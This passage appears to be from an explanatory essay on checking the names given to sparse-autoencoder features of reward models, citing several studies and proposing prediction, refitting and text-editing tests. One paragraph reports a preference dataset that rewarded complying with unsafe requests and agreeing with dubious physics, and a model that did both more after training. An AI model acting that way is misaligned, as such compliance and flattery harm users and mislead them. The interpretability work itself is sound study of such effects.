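A name should let someone who hasn't seen the numbers predict new cases. Checking it against a few examples with high values is a poor substitute, because a plausible description can fit them by chance. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o name a reward model's features from texts that activated them. It described one feature as ethical considerations, but one of the three sample texts was only an invitation to ask further questions. Testing such names on new pairs, as Movva and colleagues did, would show how often they fail. A developer could also predict people's choices from judgements based on the name alone, then measure how much accuracy is lost compared with using the original feature.

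Predicting what a chatbot will learn is harder. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) grouped sparse features into clusters and measured how much more active each cluster was in the preferred answers of Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then compared a model's answers before and after training on the dataset. The differences in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed, and 58% when the researchers predicted changes for particular kinds of request. The cluster names also led to correct predictions. Some suggested that the dataset rewarded complying with unsafe requests and agreeing with dubious physics, and both behaviours became more common after training.

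A dimension should also get a similar name when the model is refitted. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different random starting point and with a different embedding model, and found similar descriptions each time. They matched each feature to the most similar one in the other run and judged the pairs by eye, which is suggestive but gives no failure rate. Bhalla and colleagues used an automatic check, keeping an effect only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data. Splitting one model's texts in half didn't reveal the problem with repetition, which suggests also changing the language model that writes the descriptions or examples.

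The most demanding test is to change only the named property and see whether the outcome changes as predicted. Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by increasing the weight on a safety feature in their reward model. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety-related requests and barely changed for other answers, including the rejected answers to the same requests. Because the score is a weighted sum, increasing the weight could affect only answers in which the feature was active. The experiment therefore shows that the feature is fairly specific to safe answers, but not which property of their text activates it.

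To find that out, a developer has to edit the text. She could turn the bulleted lists in some answers into paragraphs with almost the same words, check that the paragraph feature changes and the others don't, and ask raters to choose between the versions. For sustainability, she could add similar sustainability advice to an answer about formal clothes and one about cutting carbon emissions. If raters object only to irrelevant advice, the addition should hurt the first answer but not the second. She should have at least two language models make the edits, in case they interpret the name differently.
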